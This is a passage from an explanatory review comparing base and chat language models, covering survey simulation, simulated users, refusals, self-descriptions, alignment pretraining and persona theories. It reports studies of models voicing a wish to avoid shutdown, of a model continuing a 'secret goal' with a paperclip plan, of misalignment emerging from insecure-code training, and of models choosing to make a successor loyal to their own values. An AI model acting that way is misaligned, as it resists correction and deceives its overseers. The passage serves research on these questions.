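The results are mixed, although Moon and colleagues write that their method consistently beats the others. The stories did better than the biography on all three surveys with Llama, but on only one with Mixtral. Stories that Mixtral wrote for a given set of traits did better on two. The improvement of up to 18% reported in the abstract corresponds to a comparison between well-matched and randomly assigned stories, so it shows the benefit of matching rather than of using stories. All the story results were three to five times as far from the full human sample as the sample's two halves were from each other.

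Moon and colleagues used base models because chat models wrote short, evasive life stories and then gave only positive, helpful answers. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the method to longer stories, also written by base models, and applies it to what partisans wrongly believe about the other side.

### Emulation and estimation compared

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the case for base models by comparing three of them, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B, with the chat models made from them, so that each pair differed only in chat training. The test used 59 four-option questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. Each model had to reproduce the answers of seven populations, one per condition: Americans in general, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with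 high incomes.

For emulation, a base model continued an interview in which the participant had already named their group, while a chat model was told to answer as a member of that group. Neither saw the answer options. Each wrote 100 answers to every question, and another language model matched each answer to an option. For estimation, the models saw the options and gave a percentage for each.

| Model | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, Wasserstein |
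|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B chat | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| OLMo 3 7B base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| OLMo 3 7B chat | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| OLMo 3 32B base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| OLMo 3 32B chat | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

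The base models emulated people more closely than the chat models did in all 21 comparisons, on both measures. The chat models' answers were too repetitive. Pairs of them were 8 to 14 times as similar in their two-word phrases, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had raised the chat models' temperature to 1.5.

The base models did better than the chat models but still did not do well. They beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 cases on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21 on total variation distance. As in the example about bills, they often placed answers near the right option rather than on it.

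The 11 wins follow a political pattern. All three base models beat the uniform guess for Democrats and very liberal people but lost to it for Republicans and very conservative people. This is partly because Democrats' real answers are further from uniform (0.325, compared with 0.250 for Republicans), which makes the uniform guess easier to beat. But the base models' errors were also larger for Republicans. Sampling noise adds a little to every emulation score, since even a perfect emulator would typically score about 0.07 with 80 usable answers per question.

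The base models also made groups such as Democrats and Republicans too alike, while the chat models exaggerated their differences. Grief-Albert and colleagues calculated the distance between each pair of the six groups in the models' answers and compared it with the real distance. Base models typically shrank the distance to about 70% of its real size, and chat models roughly doubled it.

Two batches of 80 answers from the same distribution would differ by about 0.10 on average, so random variation adds to the measured distance between groups and probably hides some of the shrinkage. The base models may therefore shrink the underlying differences by more than 30%.

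Base models also tracked which groups are close and which are far apart better than chat models did, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 against 0.35 to 0.59. But the 32B base and chat models were almost equal (0.61 and 0.59), and the 15 possible pairs of six groups are too few to support fine distinctions.

The two larger chat models estimated the percentages more accurately than their base models did. The two 7B models were about equally accurate, and both did worse than the uniform guess. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, but it has no public base model for comparison. The 32B chat model's estimates were also closer to the human data than any base model's emulated answers. Someone who needs only the percentages therefore has no reason to simulate individuals.

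Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a chat model asked to play a respondent is still playing an assistant who plays the respondent, so the answers for every group would be filtered through the same character. They acknowledge that post-training might instead reduce the variety of the output without involving any character.

The automatic judge and the age of the survey both limit the comparison. The judge agreed with a human annotator on only 74% of a sample of answers, and it could not use 13% to 21% of the base models' answers. The unusable answers may come disproportionately from certain kinds of simulated people. The survey dates from September 2019, while the models were trained on text up to 2024 or 2025, so a model that perfectly captured opinion in 2024 would lose marks. The survey's age could also give estimation an advantage, since a model that has learned Pew's published results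 can repeat them as percentages more easily than it can reproduce them through 100 simulated interviews.

### Questions that unite or divide people

Chat training helps most when people agree with one another. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and gambles, and tested 45 models. A model's score is essentially the percentage by which it reduces the error of a uniform guess:

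$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{people},\text{model})}{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{people},\text{uniform})}\right)$$

A model scores 50 if its error is 0.15 on a question where a uniform guess is off by 0.30. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. But Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities and asked the chat models to state percentages. The overall ranking therefore compares different tasks, so it doesn't contradict the finding that base models are better at emulation.

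Hu and colleagues then sorted the questions by how divided people were, measured by entropy as a fraction of its maximum. Across 13 pairs of base and chat models, chat training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with near-consensus. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased and reached zero at an entropy of around 0.8, above which the base models did better. A four-option question that splits people 90, 5, 3 and 2 has an entropy of 0.31, while the invented question about bills has an entropy of 0.82, just above the point where the base models take the lead.

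The correlation between disagreement and the gain from chat training was −0.94. It seems to be based on averages over groups of questions, so single questions could vary much more. Hu and colleagues also tried to separate two effects of chat training. They estimate that it directly adds 6.5 points, probably because chat models follow the task's instructions better, and subtracts 1.7 points by making the predicted distributions too narrow.

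The top five models, all chat models, did best on ordinary attitude questions. They did worse on questions where people had to choose an action, and often scored below a uniform guess on tests of manipulativeness or belief in conspiracies. A helpful assistant would reject many statements on these tests that plenty of real people accept.

### Spread across countries

The election and Pew surveys above covered only Americans. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) used the World Values Survey to compare simulated respondents in twelve countries. Each prompt described a real participant in about 60 words, covering age, country, religion, trust in others and general values. The models then answered six questions, for a total of 10,000 predictions.

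Besides accuracy, Ziaei measured spread, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 is ideal, a lower value means the simulated people are too alike, and a higher value means they are too different. The first four models below share one base model, and the last is a chat model that Ziaei trained further on other questions from the same survey.

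| Model | Exact answers | Wasserstein | Spread, 5 Western countries | Spread, 7 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3, supervised training | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3, plus DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tulu 3, plus RLVR | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Tulu 3 DPO, plus survey data | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised training caused most of the harm. It halved the overall spread and opened a gap between Western and other countries that the base model didn't have, while raising accuracy by less than one point. Training on survey answers raised accuracy but narrowed the spread again, to 0.11 in Nigeria.

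One question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, but Kenyans' actual answers averaged 3.44. An aid organisation working against domestic violence that relied on the simulated answers would conclude that nobody thinks it is justifiable.

Some of the base model's spread could come from mistakes. Its answers missed by 1.12 points on average, compared with 0.93 for the supervised model, and it had fewer exact matches than a baseline that always gives each question's most common answer (52.6%). Its Wasserstein distance was the lowest of all 16 models, but the uncertainty around that figure overlaps with the range for the survey-trained model. Its spread was equal in Western and other countries, but this doesn't show that its simulated Nigerians answer as real Nigerians do.

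The method itself also causes some of the loss of spread. Ziaei took each model's most likely answer for each respondent. People with the same 60-word description disagree, but the best possible guesser would give them all the same answer, which would retain a spread of only about 0.31. The survey-trained model's spread was below even that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it missed differences that the descriptions could have predicted. Sampling its answers at a temperature of 1 raised its overall spread only from 0.50 to 0.51.

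These results quantify an older criticism. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. They argue that models misrepresent identity groups and make their members seem too alike, and that prompting by identity treats the identity as if it determined what a person thinks. Base models avoid some of this flattening but may still misrepresent groups, because much of the web text about a small group is written by people outside it, and base models learn from that text too.

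### Simulated users

Developers test chatbots on simulated users, because hiring people for every round of testing is slow and expensive. Most ask a chat model to play the user. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that this is the wrong kind of model. They take the mixture of personas described earlier and make a stronger claim about it. Let $c$ be the conversation so far and $u$ the user's next message. If the training text is representative of people, and there is enough of it for training to converge, then

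$$p_{\text{base}}(u\mid c)\approx p_{\text{human}}(u\mid c)$$

A base model should write each possible message about as often as people in the same position would. According to Kang and colleagues, this no longer holds after chat training, which gives the speaker much the same personality whatever the conversation contains. The argument is weakest in assuming that the training text is "representative", and they accept that web text over-represents some people and ways of talking.

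A description that lists only a few traits leaves most details about a person unspecified, so two runs from the same description may produce a retired nurse and a student. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error, since both people fit the description. A researcher who wants to keep talking to the nurse has to add the details the model generated about her to the prompt.

One study tested seven families of models on five collections of conversations: Reddit threads, two sets of chats with AI models, and two sets in which people book services or plan trips. One test compared how well each model predicted human messages with how well it predicted its own. Base models predicted both almost equally well, while chat models predicted their own messages far better.

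A model that matched people exactly would pass this test, but so would some poor models. For example, a model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would pass, because its predictions would make all text, including its own, equally unpredictable. The second test avoids this problem by directly comparing the range of the model's messages with that of people's, on a scale where 1 means that the two are indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the two sets of AI chats, and chat models scored substantially lower.

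The difference is easiest to see in trip planning. In one example, the user had a list of private preferences, including outdoor seating. When the assistant opened by asking how they were, the human user and the base model both said they were doing well and thanked the assistant. The chat model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

On average, chat models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The automatic annotator probably exaggerated this gap, because chat models copied the wording of their list while base models paraphrased it. Still, a chatbot tested only on users simulated by chat models would rarely have to draw out what they want.

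The evidence is weaker for the order of moves in a conversation, such as asking, informing and thanking. For sequences of three moves, the distance from the human pattern (where 0 is a perfect match) was 0.330 for the base version of Mistral Small 24B and 0.346 for the chat version. For Qwen2.5 14B, the chat version was slightly closer, at 0.321 compared with 0.325 for the base version.

Base models sometimes wander off topic and may lose track of what the simulated user wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore use what they call a tandem, in which the base model writes several possible messages and a chat model picks one without changing it. The tandem came closest to the human order of moves, at 0.280, and kept nearly all of the base model's variety. BARE, described in the previous section, lets the chat model revise the text, which would bring the assistant's wording back into a simulated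 user's messages.

Some human limits are hard to imitate with either kind of model. A simulated schoolchild may know too much, because a prompt that names a child's age doesn't remove what the model learned from textbooks. Simulated plans are unreliable because people often write about what they intend and then do something else. Kang and colleagues recommend moving the conversation forward in time and asking what the person did.

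### Answer formats and checks against people

How researchers collect answers can matter as much as the model they use. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) collected 32 million simulated answers with eight methods, using ten chat models and political surveys from the United States and Germany. On the German surveys, the choice of set-up changed the accuracy score by more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, even among set-ups that beat a random baseline.

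They also reversed the answer options and replaced the options' full text with letters. In the larger models, answers read from the first token's probabilities agreed poorly across these versions (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When the models had to write out one valid option, agreement rose to 0.74. Percentages stated by the models best matched the answers of whole groups.

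Ahnert and colleagues didn't test base models, but the problem affects them too. When Grief-Albert and colleagues read answers from first-token probabilities, Qwen3 14B Base did barely better than a uniform guess, although smaller Qwen3 base models did well. They suspect that the model favoured certain positions in the answer list, so they switched to free-text answers. A base model's low score on a multiple-choice test may therefore be poor evidence of which opinions it can simulate.

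A simulation that matches people's answers on one survey may not match them on the next, so the only safe check is to compare it with human answers to the question being studied. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to validate simulations before using them as evidence about behaviour. It cites prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small human sample to correct a large set of predictions.

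Suppose that 60% of 5,000 simulated people support a policy. The researcher also surveys 200 real people and simulates each of them. Among the real people, 52% support the policy, compared with 58% of their simulated versions. The simulation overestimates support by 6 points for these 200 people, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 6 = 54%.

The gain depends on how often the simulation matches individual people's answers. The 200 people alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points. If the simulation disagrees with 20% of them, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, an improvement hardly worth the effort. At 10% disagreement, the standard error falls to 2.3 points, about what a survey of 470 people would give. The human sample has to resemble the simulated population, or the correction will be wrong.

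### Which model to use

| Task | Better choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the percentages for a survey question | A large chat model that states them | Overconfidence where people disagree |
| Generating varied interview answers | A base model with a backstory or earlier interview turns | Groups that are too alike |
| Simulating users to test a chatbot | A base model, with a chat model selecting its messages | Too much knowledge |
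| Predicting one person's answer | A chat model trained on survey answers | Too little disagreement within a country |

Neither kind of model reliably estimates the size of a difference between groups, which researchers need to decide how many people to survey. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. If the real difference is 10 points and a chat model estimates 20, the researcher will plan to survey only a quarter of the people needed. If a base model estimates 7 points, the researcher will plan to survey about twice as many people as needed, which wastes money but still detects the difference.

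The base model's errors may be acceptable in a pilot study. A researcher who reads 200 simulated answers to a draft question can discover that people might misunderstand a word or give an answer that the options don't cover. Such answers only need to appear in the sample, so their exact frequency doesn't matter.

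## What base models show about the origins of AI behaviour

Researchers also use base models as experimental controls to find out where a chat model's behaviour comes from. They give the same prompts to a chat model and to the base model it was trained from. If the base model already shows the behaviour, it may come from the pretraining text, but if only the chat model shows it, post-training is the more likely cause.

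Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can lead to the wrong conclusion about where a behaviour came from. If a recent base model shows the behaviour, it may have learned it from instructions or chatbot transcripts during mid-training, so the behaviour may originate in another model's post-training. If the base model doesn't show it, the reason may only be that the prompt doesn't resemble any document in which the behaviour would occur. Even when both models show the behaviour, post-training may have produced it afresh by a different mechanism.

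### Refusals before post-training

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although in 2024 many researchers assumed that models learn to do this only in post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful instructions. It counted responses as refusals if they began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

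The researchers used different prompts for different base models. Qwen's handled the chat version's turn markers without trouble, which suggests that it was trained on instruction data. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed the label "model" to "assistant" and added a colon. They left the usual preamble about a helpful, polite assistant out of LLaMA's prompt because it might have caused the refusals.

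A comment below the post shows how much that preamble can matter. Pythia 12B, an open base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". With the preamble it refused all of them, although it often claimed that it lacked the ability to help. A refusal rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and the 48% could easily have been much lower or higher with a different prompt.

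LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three models because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out. It still refused about half the requests, so ChatGPT transcripts can't be the only source of refusals. But its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, its chat version, gave long moral explanations. Another commenter suggested that human assistants in ordinary text also turn down harmful instructions, and that a base model would refuse less often if the prompt called it a "henchman". Changing that label and counting refusals would test the idea.

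The researchers also looked for a shared mechanism. A network processes text by computing lists of numbers called activations. They averaged these over 32 harmful instructions and over 32 harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate to above 88%. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, even when the direction came from the chat version. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two models already had.

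Removal didn't work on LLaMA 1. This may be because Qwen and Gemma had picked up refusals from chatbot text and LLaMA hadn't. However, LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction. Gemma's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its training data, which might make a refusal the most likely continuation left. The three models differ in so many ways that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

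In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) proposed a different way to test whether the ability to follow instructions comes from pretraining. They fine-tune a base model on responses alone, without the instructions. This training never pairs a request with its answer, so a model that follows instructions afterwards must have learned the connection in pretraining.

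### Statements about consciousness and identity

Chat models sometimes claim to have experiences or to fear being shut down. Checking whether base models make the same claims can help show where those claims come from. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic made this comparison in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, many of which asked whether the model would say a given first-person statement. RLHF made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down, which points to post-training. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, tended to agree that they had phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience) both before and after RLHF, which points to pretraining.

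But a base model's first-person text is weak evidence about the model itself, because the prompt determines who the "I" is. In an invented example, three kinds of speaker could be writing, and each has its own chance of claiming to be conscious:

| Speaker | Chance of the claim | Weight after "I would describe myself as" | Weight after "As an AI, I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 99% | 0.90 | 0 |
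| AI in a novel | 80% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Customer service chatbot | 10% | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The model's continuations include a claim to be conscious 96% of the time with the first prompt and 31% of the time with the second. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so neither figure measures whether it is conscious. A denial doesn't settle the question either, because it may be a prediction of what a chatbot would typically say.

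Post-training doesn't solve this problem, since it can teach a model to make such claims or to avoid them. A self-description would be stronger evidence if it were accurate about something the model couldn't have learned from its training text, such as a change researchers had just made to the model's activations. It would also help if the description stayed the same when the prompt named a different speaker.

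Some base models present themselves as ChatGPT. If a prompt sets up a conversation with an AI assistant, and most such conversations in the training data involve ChatGPT, then "I am ChatGPT, made by OpenAI" is a likely continuation no matter who trained the model. The forum post *selection pressures on lm personas* gives this explanation for finished assistants that mistakenly name OpenAI as their maker.

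The evidence from base models is mostly anecdotal. In *I thought this was a base model*, a Hugging Face discussion post, a user complains that a supposed base model acts like an assistant and denies being able to do things. Such reports seldom include the full prompt or the number of attempts. A proper test would have several base models, including an older one such as LLaMA 1, complete "Assistant: My name is" a few hundred times. The older model could still invent a name, but it should not favour ChatGPT, because its training data predates ChatGPT's release.

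### Changing what a model learns about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and warnings about dangerous AI make a model more likely to behave like the AI in those texts, an effect called self-fulfilling misalignment. Existing models differ in too many other ways for a controlled comparison, so the team trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, changing only the text about AI.

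One version used the unfiltered data. For another, the team removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The other two versions used the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose a harmful action in one version's documents and a safe action in the other's.

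The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the official specification or to the AI's own values. The researchers told the model in the prompts that it was an AI assistant. They averaged the results over eight prompt formats and put the options in both orders. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the article-based questions, but not scenarios like those in the textbook-based questions.

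| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Because the two options were presented in both orders, a model that guessed would score 50%. The unfiltered model scored 45% and the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI scored 51%, so neither shows a settled preference for harmful actions. The filtered model is better evidence for the hypothesis. It chose the safe action about two-thirds of the time although it had learned little about AI, so the removed text seems to have weakened a preference for safe actions that models learn from ordinary text.

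The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect. There were about 2,800 of them for each article question, so the model could have learned many of those answers almost directly. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions rules out simple memorisation. That drop could still come from a general rule that the AI in a document picks the responsible option, which is enough to pass a two-option test but might not guide the model's behaviour in a task with many steps. The mid-training data also contained a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so all four models had practice with the format.

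The team then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with aligned documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Differences in pretraining therefore still affected behaviour after a fairly standard open post-training recipe. But the recipe's safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, and post-training aimed at deception or power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

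After chat training, the model given extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. But adding documents about misaligned AI near the end of base training caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

When aligned documents were added throughout base training, the model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% when a tenth as many were added in an extra stage at the end. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points, but the version trained on aligned documents throughout lost 11 points on two tests of science and physical common sense. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences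 may be due to chance.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, offers a general explanation for such results. On this view, post-training refines one of many personas into the Assistant. The account makes a more specific prediction about training than the simulator and role-play accounts do. Training on a response to a prompt should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

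This would explain why training a model to write insecure code for ordinary requests can also lead it to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same responses suggest only an obedient programmer, and the broader change doesn't appear. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

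Old stories about AI also appear in models' responses. When Marks and colleagues began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. They think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded this goal. But they had already written that the model had a secret goal, so it only had to supply a plausible one.

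Marks and colleagues also compared a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its private base model. In their prompt, a user says a coin flip will decide between two tasks, one that Claude prefers and one it strongly dislikes. The text stops just before the result. In one version, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, which also swapped heads and tails, Claude generally gave the preferred task a much higher probability, while the base model's probability for that task stayed near 50%.

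Grief-Albert and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that post-training simply reduces variety. But the base model chose evenly between the tasks, so it had no favourite for post-training to strengthen, and lower variety alone can't explain why the preferred task wins in version after version. It may still explain a different effect, the similarity of simulated survey answers.

The coin flip is also awkward for the persona selection model, because the missing word belongs to the user's message. If the model only predicted text and confined the Assistant's preferences to the Assistant's lines, the coin should have stayed fair. Marks and colleagues describe several views that would allow such spillover:

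- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask.
- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses between personas and can favour certain outcomes.
- On the "narrative" view, the model continues a story about the Assistant, and the story can have a direction that no character intends.

The opposite view compares the network to an operating system that runs the characters without wanting anything. One observation favours this view over the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat markers, it treated the request as text in a programming notebook and continued with the file's closing metadata, showing no sign of a hidden agent with its own plans. But one harmless prompt would be unlikely to reveal such an agent, and Marks and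 colleagues say their observations don't settle which view is right.

The persona selection model is hard to refute by pointing to a chatbot's very unhuman mistakes. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's failed attempts to portray a consistent character. This may be true, but if every human-like response counts as support for the theory and every strange one as a failed portrayal, only predictions made in advance can test it.

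The amount of post-training could provide such a test. The theory should work best if post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do. Experiments have given mixed results on this. Models had trouble learning unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Marks and colleagues' essay raises the case where reinforcement learning uses more compute than pretraining. Marks and colleagues didn't find the theory less useful in 2025, when post-training grew a lot, but they describe this as an intuition rather than a measurement.

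### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* looks for the Assistant in the network's activations. The researchers had three chat models play 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and swarm, and recorded the average activations for each. They subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the models' default behaviour, which gave a direction in activation space called the Assistant Axis. Pushing a chat model's activations away from the Assistant end made the model more likely to give itself a human name or a birthplace, and a strong push often produced mystical prose.

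To find out whether this direction exists before post-training, they applied it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts were unfinished first-person sentences, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". At each steering strength, the models wrote 400 continuations of each prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them by topic.

Pushing the models towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, more friendly and helpful self-descriptions, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious. The researchers conclude that the Assistant came mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training added traits such as being an AI.

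This shows that the direction has a meaning in the base models, but not that they contain a ready-made Assistant, because the researchers took the direction from the chat versions. They also compared the overall layout of roles in Gemma's base and chat versions and found it nearly identical, but both versions were processing the same text, written by the chat version. The match shows that the base model represents differences between those characters, not that it would have written them.

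Both base models are recent enough to have learned from chatbot text, so a "helpful consultant" in their activations might come from text about human consultants, from ChatGPT's output, or from both. A pre-ChatGPT control like the one in the refusal study would help separate these sources, and a model trained on no text about computers would help more.

### talkie, a model of text from before 1931

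In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter base model that appeared in April 2026. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American copyright on those works has expired. A modern model asked to write as if in 1930 can still use everything it has learned about later years, while talkie should lack most of that knowledge.

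The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of compute, but on web text. The twin serves as a control, because habits that both models share can't depend on the web. Both base models are in the talkie collection on Hugging Face, so other researchers could, for example, repeat the refusal test or the "My job is to" prompts on each.

On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did similarly on basic language and number skills. Part of the remaining gap comes from poor scans. In a separate experiment, text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient for learning as human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A difference between talkie and its twin may therefore come from garbled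 text or a different mix of subjects rather than from the missing decades.

Test wording also affects scores. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, rewrote part of a common-sense test in the style of the 1800s. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie's hardly changed, from 51.2% to 52.3%. Qwen's lead shrank from 15 points to under 2 when the language no longer favoured it.

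### Surprise at later events

To see whether talkie's knowledge really stops in 1930, Levine and colleagues measured how well it predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. The measure is

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives the whole description. Dividing by bytes makes long and short descriptions comparable. Small differences mean a lot: for a text of 100 bytes, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte makes the text about a million ($2^{20}$) times less likely.

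talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern chat model, showed no such rise, so later events aren't simply harder to describe.

The measure reflects both talkie's ignorance of later events and its unfamiliarity with later language. Talkie assigns a low probability to a sentence about a satellite launch partly because of the vocabulary, even if an educated reader in 1930 might have expected space travel. The measure is therefore better for checking talkie's cutoff than for testing how well it forecasts history. Researchers could test forecasting by describing several possible outcomes in equally old-fashioned words and comparing the probabilities talkie assigns to them.

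### Learning ideas that aren't in the data

There were no programming languages in 1930, so talkie has to learn Python from the prompt or work it out from other knowledge. In one test, talkie and several smaller historical models received some example functions, followed by a new problem from HumanEval, a standard programming test. A model got credit if any of 100 attempts was right. The historical models scored far below those trained on web text, though larger ones did slightly better.

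All the correct programs were either a single line or a small change to an example. For the best one, the prompt showed a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

The scoring makes this hard to judge, because a solution that a model finds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100. Copying the encoder with one character changed is an obvious attempt, and only a few such changes would make a working program. The share of attempts that succeeded would be more informative, especially compared with the share that made other one-character changes. Still, the result shows that talkie can continue a kind of document that is absent from its training data, which is some evidence that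 in-context learning doesn't require prior examples of the same task.

Levine and colleagues also mention a more ambitious test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The test is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A single later textbook leaking into the training data could ruin this test, whereas a few leaked pages hardly affect an average over thousands of events.

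### How later text gets in

talkie's data does contain leaks. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion version also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but a wrong date in a catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book can slip through. Newer scanning software adds another risk, since it uses AI models that sometimes insert modern facts.

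Luo and colleagues found another source of post-1913 text while building TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff. Libraries may date all volumes of a journal by its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can be listed as older than 1913. They traced the model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to volumes misdated in this way.

They also asked several historical models about 1,744 events and had a modern model judge the answers. By the more lenient standard, the answers from talkie's chat version showed knowledge of 53.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones. The base version scored 8.8% and 0.3%. It had the same pretraining, so its low score on older events probably means it often failed to treat the prompt as a question to answer. This kind of test can therefore miss leaks of post-cutoff information in a base model.

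### Modern influence in the chat version

Levine and colleagues tried to keep modern habits out of talkie's post-training. They started with questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. But to improve the results, they then used direct preference optimization (DPO) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, followed by supervised training on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

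After reinforcement learning, the smaller version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Its pretraining text predates the web, so this behaviour is unusually easy to trace and most likely came from the AI feedback.

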